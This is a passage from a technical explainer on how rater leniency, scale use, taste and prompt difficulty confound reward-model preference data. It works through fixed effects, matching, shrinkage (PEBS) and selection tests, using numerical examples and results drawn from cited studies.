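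A rater preference for the left side adds a constant to the score of whichever response appears there. Suppose the better response leads by 1 and the preference adds 0.5. The better response then wins 82 percent of comparisons when it is on the left and 62 percent when it is on the right. If sides are assigned at random, the better response wins 72 percent overall, close to the 73 percent it would win without the preference. If a new model's responses always appear on the left, its lead is overstated by the full 0.5. When sides vary and the data record them, an analyst can estimate the preference. Stata's description of McFadden's model includes an intercept for every alternative except one, since only relative differences matter. With two positions, there is one intercept, which measures the preference for left over right.

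Raters who may answer "about the same" can have different tie thresholds. Two raters who both perceive a gap of 1 between two responses will give different labels if one reports a preference for any gap above 0.5 and the other only for gaps above 2. If developers drop the ties, as many would, the remaining pairs come disproportionately from the rater with the lower threshold, whose tastes then count for more.

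### Pairs that cross raters or prompts

The cancellation requires that one person judged both responses. When different people rated them, the difference becomes:

difference = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + (first rater's leniency − second rater's leniency) + noise

If Ana rated a terse response 7 and Ben rated a detailed one 4, this gives the terse response a lead of −1 + 4 = 3 points. The Bradley-Terry loss does not correct for this, because it receives only the label and treats the pair like any other. HelpSteer has this risk because its raters scored each response on its own.

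A pair can also contain responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and argue that comparing across prompts gives better labels. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and raters find large differences easier to judge. In Sun and colleagues' model, raters label about 67 percent of pairs correctly when the variance in quality, scaled by the raters' ability, is 1, and about 78 percent when it is 4.

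They count the prompt's average quality as part of the true reward. Under the additive model, the reward difference between answers to two different prompts includes the difference between the prompt terms. If an answer wins because it responds to an easier question, the label is correct as a judgment of overall quality, but it provides little information about how to answer either question.

### The incidental parameters problem

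Estimating a constant for each stratum can bias other estimates when the strata are small. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this problem in 1948, and statisticians call such constants incidental parameters. Suppose each of many raters gives two ratings that differ only through noise. Each rater's estimated mean is the midpoint of the two ratings, so the ratings are closer to it, on average, than to the rater's true mean. The maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance is therefore half the true value on average. Adding raters does not remove the bias, because each new rater adds another mean to estimate.

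The problem doesn't affect the slope in linear models, which is why dummies gave the right answer for Ana and Ben, but in a logistic model it distorts the slope too. Suppose many raters each give a thumbs up or down to one better response and one worse response, and an analyst fits a dummy for every rater. Let g be the model's estimate of the quality gap.

A rater who gave two thumbs up or two thumbs down contributes nothing to the estimate of g, because a very large positive or negative dummy fits both labels whatever g is. For a rater who gave one of each, the best-fitting dummy makes the inputs to the sigmoid g/2 for the better response and −g/2 for the worse one. If the better response got the thumbs up, the probability of the two labels is sigmoid(g/2) × sigmoid(g/2). The fitted g is therefore the value at which sigmoid(g/2) equals the share of mixed-label raters who favoured the better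 response.

If the true gap is 1, that share is sigmoid(1), or 73 percent. The analyst gets g/2 = 1, so g = 2. The conditional likelihood would match sigmoid(g) to the same 73 percent and give g = 1. *The equivalence of two estimators of the fixed-effects logit model* (Abrevaya, 1997) shows that with two observations per group, rescaling the dummy estimate gives exactly Chamberlain's conditional estimate.

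Greene simulated what happens with larger groups. Each simulation had 1,000 groups, whose constants were correlated with the features, and a true coefficient of 1. These are the average estimates from logistic models with dummies:

| Observations per group | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 2.02 | 1.70 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.07 |

Increasing the number of groups from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce the bias. Dummies can add more bias than the confounding they remove. Greene estimated two coefficients, both with a true value of 1, in a probit model (which uses a normal curve in place of the logistic one) with three observations per group. The estimates averaged 1.87 and 1.77 with dummies, and 0.95 and 0.66 in a model with no group terms.

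The incidental parameters problem therefore depends on how many labels are used to estimate each constant. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) stresses that the problem does not arise when the number of groups is fixed and each group keeps growing. PRISM participants rated 49 responses each on average. If someone recoded their scores as good or bad, dummies for participants would inflate a logistic model's coefficients only slightly, but dummies for PRISM's opening prompts, which have at most four responses each, would inflate them a great deal. Adding constants for time periods introduces further bias. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016) describes software that corrects both biases and is designed for data with a moderately large number of observations in each dimension.

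Doubling every score would not change which response a reward model ranks first, but it would make the model overconfident. A true preference of 73 percent would come out as 88 percent. Standard training on preference pairs avoids this problem because it never estimates the constants.

### Exact matching

Another way to hold circumstances constant is to compare only responses that share them. Rubin (1976), in *Assignment of Treatment Group on the Basis of a Covariate*, explains this approach for an experiment that assigns treatment based on a single known characteristic. The analyst compares treated and untreated people with the same value of that characteristic, then averages the differences over its distribution in the population of interest.

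To match exactly on rater, prompt and batch, an analyst sorts the preference labels into cells that agree on all three, compares responses within each cell, and averages the differences. Matching Ana's and Ben's ratings on rater alone gives 8 − 7 = 1 for Ana and 4 − 3 = 1 for Ben, so the average is 1 regardless of how they are weighted. When the differences vary between cells, matching and fixed effects can give different estimates because they weight the cells differently.

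*Stata*'s manual illustrates the link to conditional logit with 56 pairs of infants, each pairing a low-birthweight infant with a regular-birthweight infant whose mother was the same age. In 26 pairs, both mothers smoked or neither did, so those pairs don't contribute to the estimate of smoking's effect. In 22 pairs only the mother of the low-birthweight infant smoked, and in 8 only the other mother did. The matched odds ratio is 22/8 = 2.75, and *clogit* gives the same number. The same calculation applies to preference pairs. If exactly one response in each of 30 pairs cites a source, and that response is preferred in 22 of them, the estimated advantage of citing a source is log(22/8), or about 1 on the reward model's scale.

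Matching on the combination of rater, prompt and batch assumes less than the additive model does. Suppose Ana is lenient in general but harsh on all poems. One constant for Ana and one for each prompt cannot capture this, because her leniency varies with the prompt. Comparing two of her ratings for the same poem request cancels her harshness. The equivalent fixed-effects model has one constant per combination, which leaves far fewer labels in each stratum.

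Neither method removes confounding by a cause that varies within a cell. Rubin's argument holds only if the matched characteristic alone decided the treatment. If Ana tends to see detailed responses late in a session, when she is tired and strict, matching on rater, prompt and batch still leaves those responses at a disadvantage.

### Separating raters from batches

Separate constants for raters and batches have an advantage over matching on both: they allow comparisons between cells. To do this, the data must show how much of a difference comes from the rater and how much from the batch. Suppose Ana and Ben rate terse responses in two batches, and everyone scores 1 point lower in the second batch:

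| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 |

Suppose Ana rated only batch 1 and gave it a 7, while Ben rated only batch 2 and gave it a 2. Ben might be 4 points stricter and batch 2 might score 1 point lower, or Ben might be 5 points stricter and the batches identical. More ratings of batch 1 by Ana and batch 2 by Ben would not show which is true, but a rating of batch 2 by Ana would. If she gave it a 6, the 1-point drop from batch 1 would be the effect of the batch, because the rater is the same, and the 4-point gap between her and Ben on batch 2 would be their difference in leniency.

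The fourth cell can then test the additive model, which predicts a 3 from Ben in batch 1. Alternatively, it can measure a difference between responses. Suppose that Ben's responses in batch 2 are detailed, worth 1 point more, so that the rating there is 3. Dano and colleagues describe the calculation:

(Ana in batch 1 − Ana in batch 2) − (Ben in batch 1 − Ben in batch 2) = (7 − 6) − (3 − 3) = 1

Each rater and each batch appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all four constants cancel and the effect of detail remains. Since every weight is 1 or −1, the same combination also works for yes-or-no labels in a logistic model.

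With many raters and batches, the condition is easiest to see in a network where each rater and each batch is a point, and a line joins each rater to every batch they worked on. The constants are comparable if a path of lines connects their points. Ana can be compared with a third rater, Cara, even if they shared no batch, as long as Ben shared one batch with Ana and another with Cara. The estimate of Cara's leniency relative to Ana's then contains the errors from both links, so it is imprecise if the chain is long or depends on a single shared rater.

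Economists use the same network to separate the effects of workers and firms on wages, where people who change jobs link the firms. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) explains that each connected part of the network needs its own reference point, and that researchers usually keep only the largest part. In the interview ratings that Zhang and Esposito analysed, the first reviewer had scored all 14 batches, so all the ratings were in one connected part. Collectors can also create links on purpose, for instance by having everyone rate a few anchor items.

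The condition also applies to raters and prompts. PRISM participants rated only responses to their own prompts, so each participant and their prompts form a separate group with no link to the others. In Community Alignment, shared prompts connect the annotators.

A missing link between islands does not affect comparisons within an island. If Ana rates both kinds of response in batch 1 and Ben rates both kinds in batch 2, subtracting each rater's mean removes the rater and batch terms together, and the effect of detail is still 1. A link is necessary for comparisons across islands, such as comparing a new model's responses, which appear only in batch 2 and were rated only by Ben, with responses in batch 1.

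## Raters who differ in leniency, scale use and taste

So far Ana and Ben have differed mainly in leniency, which cancels out when the same rater judges both responses. Raters also differ in scale use (how widely they spread their ratings) and in taste (how they weight features such as length or caution).

A straight line for each rater describes leniency and scale use:

rating by rater j = a_j + b_j × r(x, y) + noise

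A lenient rater has a high intercept a_j, and a rater who spreads scores widely has a large slope b_j. Raters who differ only in these two numbers still agree on r(x, y), so they rank responses the same way as long as their slopes are positive. Taste requires a separate score for each rater, which applies personal weights w_j to features φ of the response:

r_j(x, y) = w_j1 × φ_1(x, y) + w_j2 × φ_2(x, y) + …

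The table shows how each difference would change one rater's scores for three answers.

| | Terse | Detailed | Detailed, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 15 points more lenient | 55 | 75 | 85 |
| Half the spread around 50 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Deducts 30 for length | 40 | 30 | 40 |

Of leniency, scale use and taste, only taste changes how a rater ranks answers, but the three are easy to confuse when there are few ratings. A rater who has scored only long answers, and scored them low, may be strict or may dislike length. We would need that rater's scores for short answers to find out.

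### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testing faced the problem of strict and lenient examiners long before reward models existed. The standard treatment is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to human ratings of summaries on several dimensions:

log(P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = quality − rater severity − dimension severity − threshold_c

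Severity is leniency with the sign reversed. The threshold measures how hard it is to move from one score to the next. Suppose a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. A rater with a severity of 1 who gives it one of those scores chooses the 4 only 27 percent of the time.

The model has no parameters for each rater's slope or personal taste. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain that this is deliberate. In the Rasch tradition, analysts treat data that don't fit as evidence of a problem with the raters, the items or the thing being measured, and they investigate it instead of adding parameters. Other psychometricians have added them. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes versions in which raters differ in consistency, and notes that severity may change during an assessment.

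### PEBS: a line for each rater

In *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), Raj (2026) applies the straight-line model to reward models. Raj trained one reward model on pooled preference pairs from PRISM, then kept it fixed and fitted a line for each rater to convert the model's score into that rater's score from 1 to 100.

A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each rater's intercept and slope towards the average of all raters. This is shrinkage:

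final estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average estimate

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Raj estimates τ² as the variance of the fitted values minus the part expected from sampling error. A rater's own estimate gets more weight when the true values vary more across raters and when it is based on more ratings.

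On PRISM, the intercepts have a variance of about 116, and individual ratings scatter around the common line with a standard deviation of 23.5. Raj centres the reward model's scores for each rater, so V for an intercept is the noise variance divided by the number of ratings. With five ratings, V is about 110 and ω is 0.51. If those five ratings put a rater 20 points above average, PEBS uses about 10 points. PRISM raters average 49 ratings, which gives an ω of 0.91.

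Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by fitting the lines to four-fifths of each rater's scores and predicting the rest:

| Prediction | Error (points, root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Reward model with no calibration | 27.13 |
| One common line for all raters | 25.52 |
| Each rater's own line, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58 percent compared with the common line. Shrinking only the intercepts reduced it by 7.46 percent and shrinking only the slopes by 0.74 percent, so on PRISM most of the gain comes from knowing how high a rater scores on average. The intercept gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, because a rater's average is useful without any information about the responses.

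That average reflects more than leniency, because PRISM participants rated only responses to their own prompts. In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, the gain from PEBS fell to 5.88 percent and the gain from intercepts alone fell to 4.70 percent. Some of the apparent difference between raters was therefore probably a difference between conversations. P-GenRM, which groups raters into learned types, did better than PEBS in the same test, with a gain of 8.13 percent.

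A rater's demographics cannot replace the rater's own scores. Raj compared the fitted lines with six traits, including age, education and political orientation. Only the link between gender and the intercept remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2 percent of the variance.

#### What the lines cannot improve

PEBS can't change how often the reward model picks the response a rater preferred, as long as the rater's line has a positive slope. If the reward model scores two responses at 1.2 and 0.8, any such line keeps them in that order. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but accuracy on pairs was 68.34 percent with both PEBS and the common line.

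The Bradley-Terry loss can change because it depends on the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. On held-out pairs it fell by 5.7 percent on average, with a median change near zero. Raj attributes the average drop to a minority of raters with unusual intercepts. But an intercept cancels when the same rater judges both responses, so for those pairs only the slopes could have changed the loss.

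Shrinkage also leaves some leniency in place by design. At a weight of 0.51, it corrects only about half of a rater's distance from the average. If lenient raters also tend to see terse responses, about half of the resulting bias remains, whereas a fixed effect would remove all of it. In exchange, PEBS gives steadier predictions for raters with few labels. It is better suited to predicting a rater's next score than to removing confounding. Predictions still got worse for 28.1 percent of raters, and Raj recommends checking whether these raters come disproportionately from minorities.

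#### Where PEBS fails

**Raters with fewer than five ratings.** When a rater has no ratings, PEBS makes the same predictions as the common line. It predicts worse than the common line with about three ratings and better with five or more. Three points are too few to estimate a line well, especially if the reward model gave all three responses similar scores. In theory, the correct weight never makes predictions worse on average, so the loss at three ratings must come from errors in the estimated quantities or from assumptions that don't hold. Without shrinkage, a rater's own line needs about 20 ratings to predict as well as the common line.

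**Ordinal data.** Raj derives a formula that uses a small pilot to forecast the gain. On four datasets of numerical scores, its forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain. On MultiPref, where raters choose among five degrees of preference, it forecast a gain of 18 percent, but the actual gain was 0.5 percent. PEBS assumes that ratings scatter around a line in a bell curve, which doesn't fit answers that can take only five values and bunch on some of them.

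In another test, Raj trained reward models to predict HelpSteer2's coherence scores. PEBS cut the error by 42 percent with Phi-3-medium, but nearly tripled it with Llama-3-8B and doubled it with Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi reward models gave nearly the same score to everything, and a slope is hard to estimate when the scores barely vary. Raj treats this as a symptom and does not claim to know the cause. The failure may also have little to do with differences between raters, because HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters and Raj used its five attributes as stand-ins. When Raj tested three reward models on real raters from PRISM and PluriHarms (a dataset of harm ratings), PEBS improved the results in all six combinations.

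The division between intercepts and slopes on PRISM does not hold on PluriHarms. There, PEBS cut the error by 9.66 percent, but shrinking only the intercepts or only the slopes gave worse predictions than the common line did.

### How taste survives pairing

In a preference pair, a rater's intercept cancels and a positive slope only makes the choice more or less decisive. Taste remains in full:

gap for rater j = w_j1 × (φ_1(x, y) − φ_1(x, y′)) + w_j2 × (φ_2(x, y) − φ_2(x, y′)) + …

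Suppose Ana's score for a detailed answer is 1 lower than her score for a terse one, while Ben's is 2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Ana prefers the detailed answer 27 percent of the time and Ben 88 percent. Neither cares whether the prompt asks for code or an essay. But Ana labels 80 percent of the coding pairs and Ben labels 80 percent of the essay pairs:

| | Ana's share of labels | Ben's share of labels | Detailed answer wins |
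|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 39% |
| Essays | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 76% |

A reward model trained on these labels will learn to score detailed code answers 0.44 lower and detailed essay answers 1.14 higher. This pattern comes entirely from which raters labelled the code answers and which labelled the essays, but someone inspecting the model might conclude that programmers want short answers.

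A single rater judged both responses in each pair, so a fixed effect for each rater changes nothing. An analyst has to compare each rater's choices across the two kinds of prompt instead. Ana prefers the detailed answer 27 percent of the time on both kinds, and Ben prefers it 88 percent of the time on both, which shows that the kind of prompt has no effect. The analyst can also weight the labels so that Ana and Ben count equally on each kind of prompt, and detailed answers then win 57 percent of the time on both kinds. Both corrections need rater IDs and overlap, which here means that Ana and Ben each labelled some pairs of both kinds.

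### Pooling raters with different tastes

Weighting the two raters equally still does not average their scores. Their gaps of −1 and +2 average 0.5, but the resulting win rate of 57 percent corresponds to a gap of only 0.3.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when hidden context affects the pooled labels, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, the voting rule that made B beat A in the earlier example of three responses.

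The proof assumes unlimited data, in which every pair appears equally often and the mix of raters is the same for every pair. Ana and Ben's labels violate the last condition because Ana provides 80 percent of the labels on code and 20 percent on essays. The reward model therefore gives her preferences more weight on code than on essays.

A Borda count also ignores how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that information about the grant makes a response 1 point worse for 80 percent of users and 10 points better for the other 20 percent. The average user gains 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), yet the response loses 80 percent of comparisons with one that omits the information.

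Siththaranjan and colleagues model raters who always pick the option they like more, so mild and strong preferences produce the same label. They prove that no method can then always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons. The ranking can be recovered if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. A shared feature such as length breaks this condition, because a rater who dislikes one long answer tends to dislike the others.

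In principle, training on numerical ratings with a squared-error loss recovers the average. But a rating of 10 may come from someone who cares a great deal or from someone who uses the whole scale, so ratings reintroduce the problem of scale use, which comparisons mostly avoid.

One partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 when they pooled the two. The method had therefore detected a conflict without using information about which label was which. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful reply to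 a safe one 25 percent of the time. A model that ranked replies by the low end of their predicted range did so 13 percent of the time, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The conflict in this test came from different instructions to raters, and a difference in taste between raters may be harder to detect.

### Evidence for stable tastes

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for personal tastes in PRISM and Community Alignment. They split each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and penalized large deviations. Setting every deviation to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

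The deviations contributed nothing measurable. On Community Alignment, removing them changed accuracy on held-out pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points. On both datasets, a rater's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of a randomly chosen rater did. Restricting the analysis to Community Alignment raters with at least 200 pairs made no difference.

The method does find strong tastes when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues built artificial raters with conflicting tastes, and personal weights predicted their choices 91 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a single shared set. They also planted two opposing tastes in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The method could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that their chosen reward model does not represent in a simple form.

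Claims of large gains from personal weights need checking for simpler causes. The released code for an earlier method, LoRe, formatted rejected responses as a list with brackets and quotation marks but left chosen responses as plain text, so the model could distinguish them by punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent.

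Together with Raj's results, this suggests that pairing removes the differences between PRISM raters that are easiest to measure. The Ana and Ben example remains plausible, because a difference between groups of raters can bias a comparison even if it is too small to improve predictions for any one person. But these results are a reason not to assume that every disagreement reflects a stable taste.

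### Raters who contradict themselves

Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these prompts equivalent, but the same annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases.

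They then measured each annotator's inconsistency on topics such as self-harm or privacy by dividing the variance of the annotator's ratings within a topic by the variance expected in a random selection of their ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random noise, it would not push ratings in one direction.

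Another possible explanation for this finding is that the consistency measure partly detects differences in taste. A topic contains both mild and severe prompts. An annotator who considers everything about self-harm dangerous will rate the topic's prompts similarly and count as consistent. One who objects only to the worst prompts will give varied ratings, with a lower average rating, and count as inconsistent.

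Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6 percent of prompts. In the test described in their appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators and compared the majority verdict with that of the full pool. The verdict flipped on 17 of 150 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The reported figure appears to be the sum of both counts, but only the first reflects filtering, which would therefore change about 11 percent of verdicts. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

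Removing a few bad raters would not solve the problem, because inconsistency depends more on the topic than on the person. In a mixed-effects model of the inconsistency measure, the variance was 0.008 for annotators, 0.036 for topics and 0.026 for the residual. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predict inconsistency. Annotators do differ considerably in how harshly they rate, as the 13-point gap between the two halves shows, but the inconsistency measure does not capture this difference.

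Some annotators have stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, and finds that they differed in which labels they favoured and how they wrote their explanations. The study covers few people and a different task, so it doesn't show how common such habits are in preference data.

### The rater-state hypothesis

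A rater's taste may also shift with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. They write the rater's score as r(x, y | s), where s is the rater's state. If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the probability of choosing the validating reply by δ in those labels, the probability across all labels changes by f × δ.

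For example, if strain affects 20 percent of labels and adds 15 percentage points to the chance that raters choose the favoured reply, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap grows by 0.12. Training a policy on the reward model can magnify this preference, because the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

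These numbers are illustrative, and the hypothesis is untested. The evidence of distress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, and it does not show that strain changes anyone's preferences between responses. The most direct test would be to check whether raters favour validating replies more as they see more disturbing material, but only companies and their vendors hold the necessary records. Even a positive result could reflect a change in the tasks that raters received. The hypothesis would look weaker if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and instructions, or if individual raters did not drift during a session. Drift during a session would not point to distress in particular, because fatigue could also cause it.

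### Differences as values

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should represent differences between raters instead of removing them, and recommends that dataset builders publish each annotator's labels. It notes that HelpSteer2, which first provided only averages, now includes individual annotations.

The reply is strongest for taste. If Ben likes detailed answers, there is no error to correct, and a single score will disappoint either him or Ana. The reply also applies, less strongly, to leniency and scale use. A rater with a low average may have seen bad answers rather than been strict. A low-income student who rates the Pell Grant information far above everything else may be stretching the scale, or may need the money. Subtracting intercepts and equalising slopes would remove these real differences in opinion along with the rating habits.

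*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that comes from differing perspectives from disagreement caused by ambiguous text, unclear guidelines or poor work. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the two kinds need different treatment. A developer might personalise a model for people with different values, but should rewrite the instructions if one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Repeating questions can't distinguish these two cases, because raters answer consistently in both.

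Developers who want a reward model to represent raters' values also have to deal with confounding first. To give Ana and Ben an equal say, they need to know that most of the coding labels came from Ana. Otherwise, the reward model applies Ana's taste to code and Ben's to essays, whatever programmers and essay writers prefer.

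## Prompt difficulty and scores that must be compared across prompts

Some prompts get low scores no matter who judges the responses. People tend to call these prompts difficult, but the word has three meanings, and each affects preference data differently.

### Three meanings of difficulty

A prompt can be difficult in the sense that language models answer it badly. If every answer to a question about an obscure tax rule is poor, all of them get low scores. This difficulty acts as a prompt offset, the additive term that cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt.

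A prompt can also be difficult for raters because its responses are almost equally good. Any current model can name the capital of France, so the average quality of the responses is high, but a rater who has to pick the better of two correct answers is close to guessing.

Finally, the judgment itself can be difficult. Suppose one of two long proofs contains a fatal error halfway through. The proofs differ greatly in quality, but a rater who misses the error may choose either.

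Small gaps and hard judgments both make labels noisier. In the model that Sun and colleagues use, a rater labels a pair correctly with probability sigmoid(β × gap), where β is the rater's ability. They hold β constant within each experiment, but it could also vary with the prompt:

| | Gap in quality | β | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Nearly equal answers | 0.25 | 1 | 56% |
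| Proofs that are hard to check | 1 | 0.25 | 56% |

The labels depend only on the product β × gap, so nobody can tell from them whether the answers were close in quality or hard to judge. A reward model would learn a gap of 0.25 in both cases, which is correct for the nearly equal answers but only a quarter of the true gap for the proofs. A collector could distinguish the two cases by giving the same pairs to experts, who should agree about the proofs but still split over the nearly equal answers.

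In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 compare pairs of responses directly. It agreed with the reference labels on 66.3 percent of pairs with small gaps in quality and 94.1 percent of pairs with large ones. The paper also illustrates how ambiguous "difficulty" is, since Landesberg uses the word for something that moves all the responses to a prompt up or down together, but also calls prompts "hard" when their responses are close in quality.

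### Do reward models agree on which prompts are difficult?

In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. They had a language model write ten responses to each prompt and averaged the rewards, with lower averages indicating harder prompts. When two reward models, one trained on preference pairs (Skywork-Reward) and one trained on ratings (ArmoRM), ranked the prompts by difficulty, the Spearman correlation was about 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. Both models placed more than 9,400 of the same prompts in their most difficult quarter of roughly 15,000, an overlap of about 60 percent, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. When the reward model stayed the same and a different language model wrote the responses, the correlation was about 0.68.

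This agreement can arise even though preference pairs leave the offset undetermined, because a reward model is a single function of the text. If it learns from pairs that irrelevant answers lose, it will probably give low scores to all the answers to a prompt when they are all irrelevant.

Two reward models can also share a mistake. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set into halves by length. All 17 models they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed between the halves. Ranking prompts by average reward would therefore make some long prompts seem more difficult than human ratings suggest.

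### When the offset matters

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to each of two prompts. The table shows what happens when every score for prompt B rises by the same amount.

| Added to B | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Best two of four | All above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | A1, A2 | A1, A2 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | A1, B1 | A1, A2, B1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | B1, B2 | All four |

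The score gap within each prompt is 0.8 in every row, so the three versions fit any set of same-prompt comparisons equally well. A developer who selects the best response to each prompt gets A1 and B1 from all three versions. Selecting the best half of the pool gives a different dataset for each version, and with a fixed score threshold, the number of responses kept also varies by version.

In practice too, a score threshold chosen on one set of prompts can keep a different share of responses on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30 percent of the responses to one half of their HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the same thresholds kept between 26 and 35 percent. On HelpSteer2, they kept between 46 and 60 percent for five of six reward models. Some of that increase may be because the HelpSteer2 responses are better, since different models wrote them.

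The offset can also distort comparisons between language models that answered different prompts. A model that happened to get prompts with high offsets will look better than it is, which is confounding by prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski simulated this in 20 trials by randomly giving five language models different mixes of prompts. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the trials, depending on the reward model. Giving every language model the same prompts removes the problem.

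Differences between prompts can also make a judge look more useful than it is. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

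This was partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were ties. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking it to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21 to 61 percent. A developer who needs the best response to each prompt should therefore measure accuracy within prompts, but filtering a pool drawn from many prompts also requires information about the prompts themselves, which within-prompt accuracy doesn't measure.

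### Poolwise: testing selection across prompts

Poolwise, the protocol that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski propose, measures how well a reward model filters a pool of responses to many prompts. It requires a score for each response and an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings. The evaluator keeps a fixed share of the pool, usually the 30 percent with the highest scores, and calculates the average quality of those responses. The protocol reports accuracy within prompts separately, so that a strong result on one measure does not obscure a weak result on the other.

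Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this protocol to test whether training a reward model on each prompt's average rating improves selection. Their training set contained 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. They trained three versions of the same model:

- **Correct means.** The loss penalises errors in the gaps between a prompt's responses, and also the difference between their average score and their average rating.
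- **Permuted means.** The loss is the same, except that each prompt gets the average rating of another, randomly chosen prompt.
- **Omitted means.** The loss penalises only errors in the gaps.

For example, if people rated the four responses to a prompt 4, 4, 3 and 3, the correct-means version learns to give them an average score of 3.5. The permuted-means version might learn to give them an average of 1.5, taken from another prompt with poor responses. The omitted-means version can give them any average. The correct-means and permuted-means versions have the same kind of target with the same spread, so comparing them shows whether the averages contain useful information.

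They trained models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, each with five random seeds, and tested them on 1,123 other prompts. Helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4.

| | Kept responses, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Kept responses, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.345 | 0.753 | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| Permuted means | 3.234 | 0.747 | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| Omitted means | 3.226 | 0.761 | 3.202 | 0.742 |

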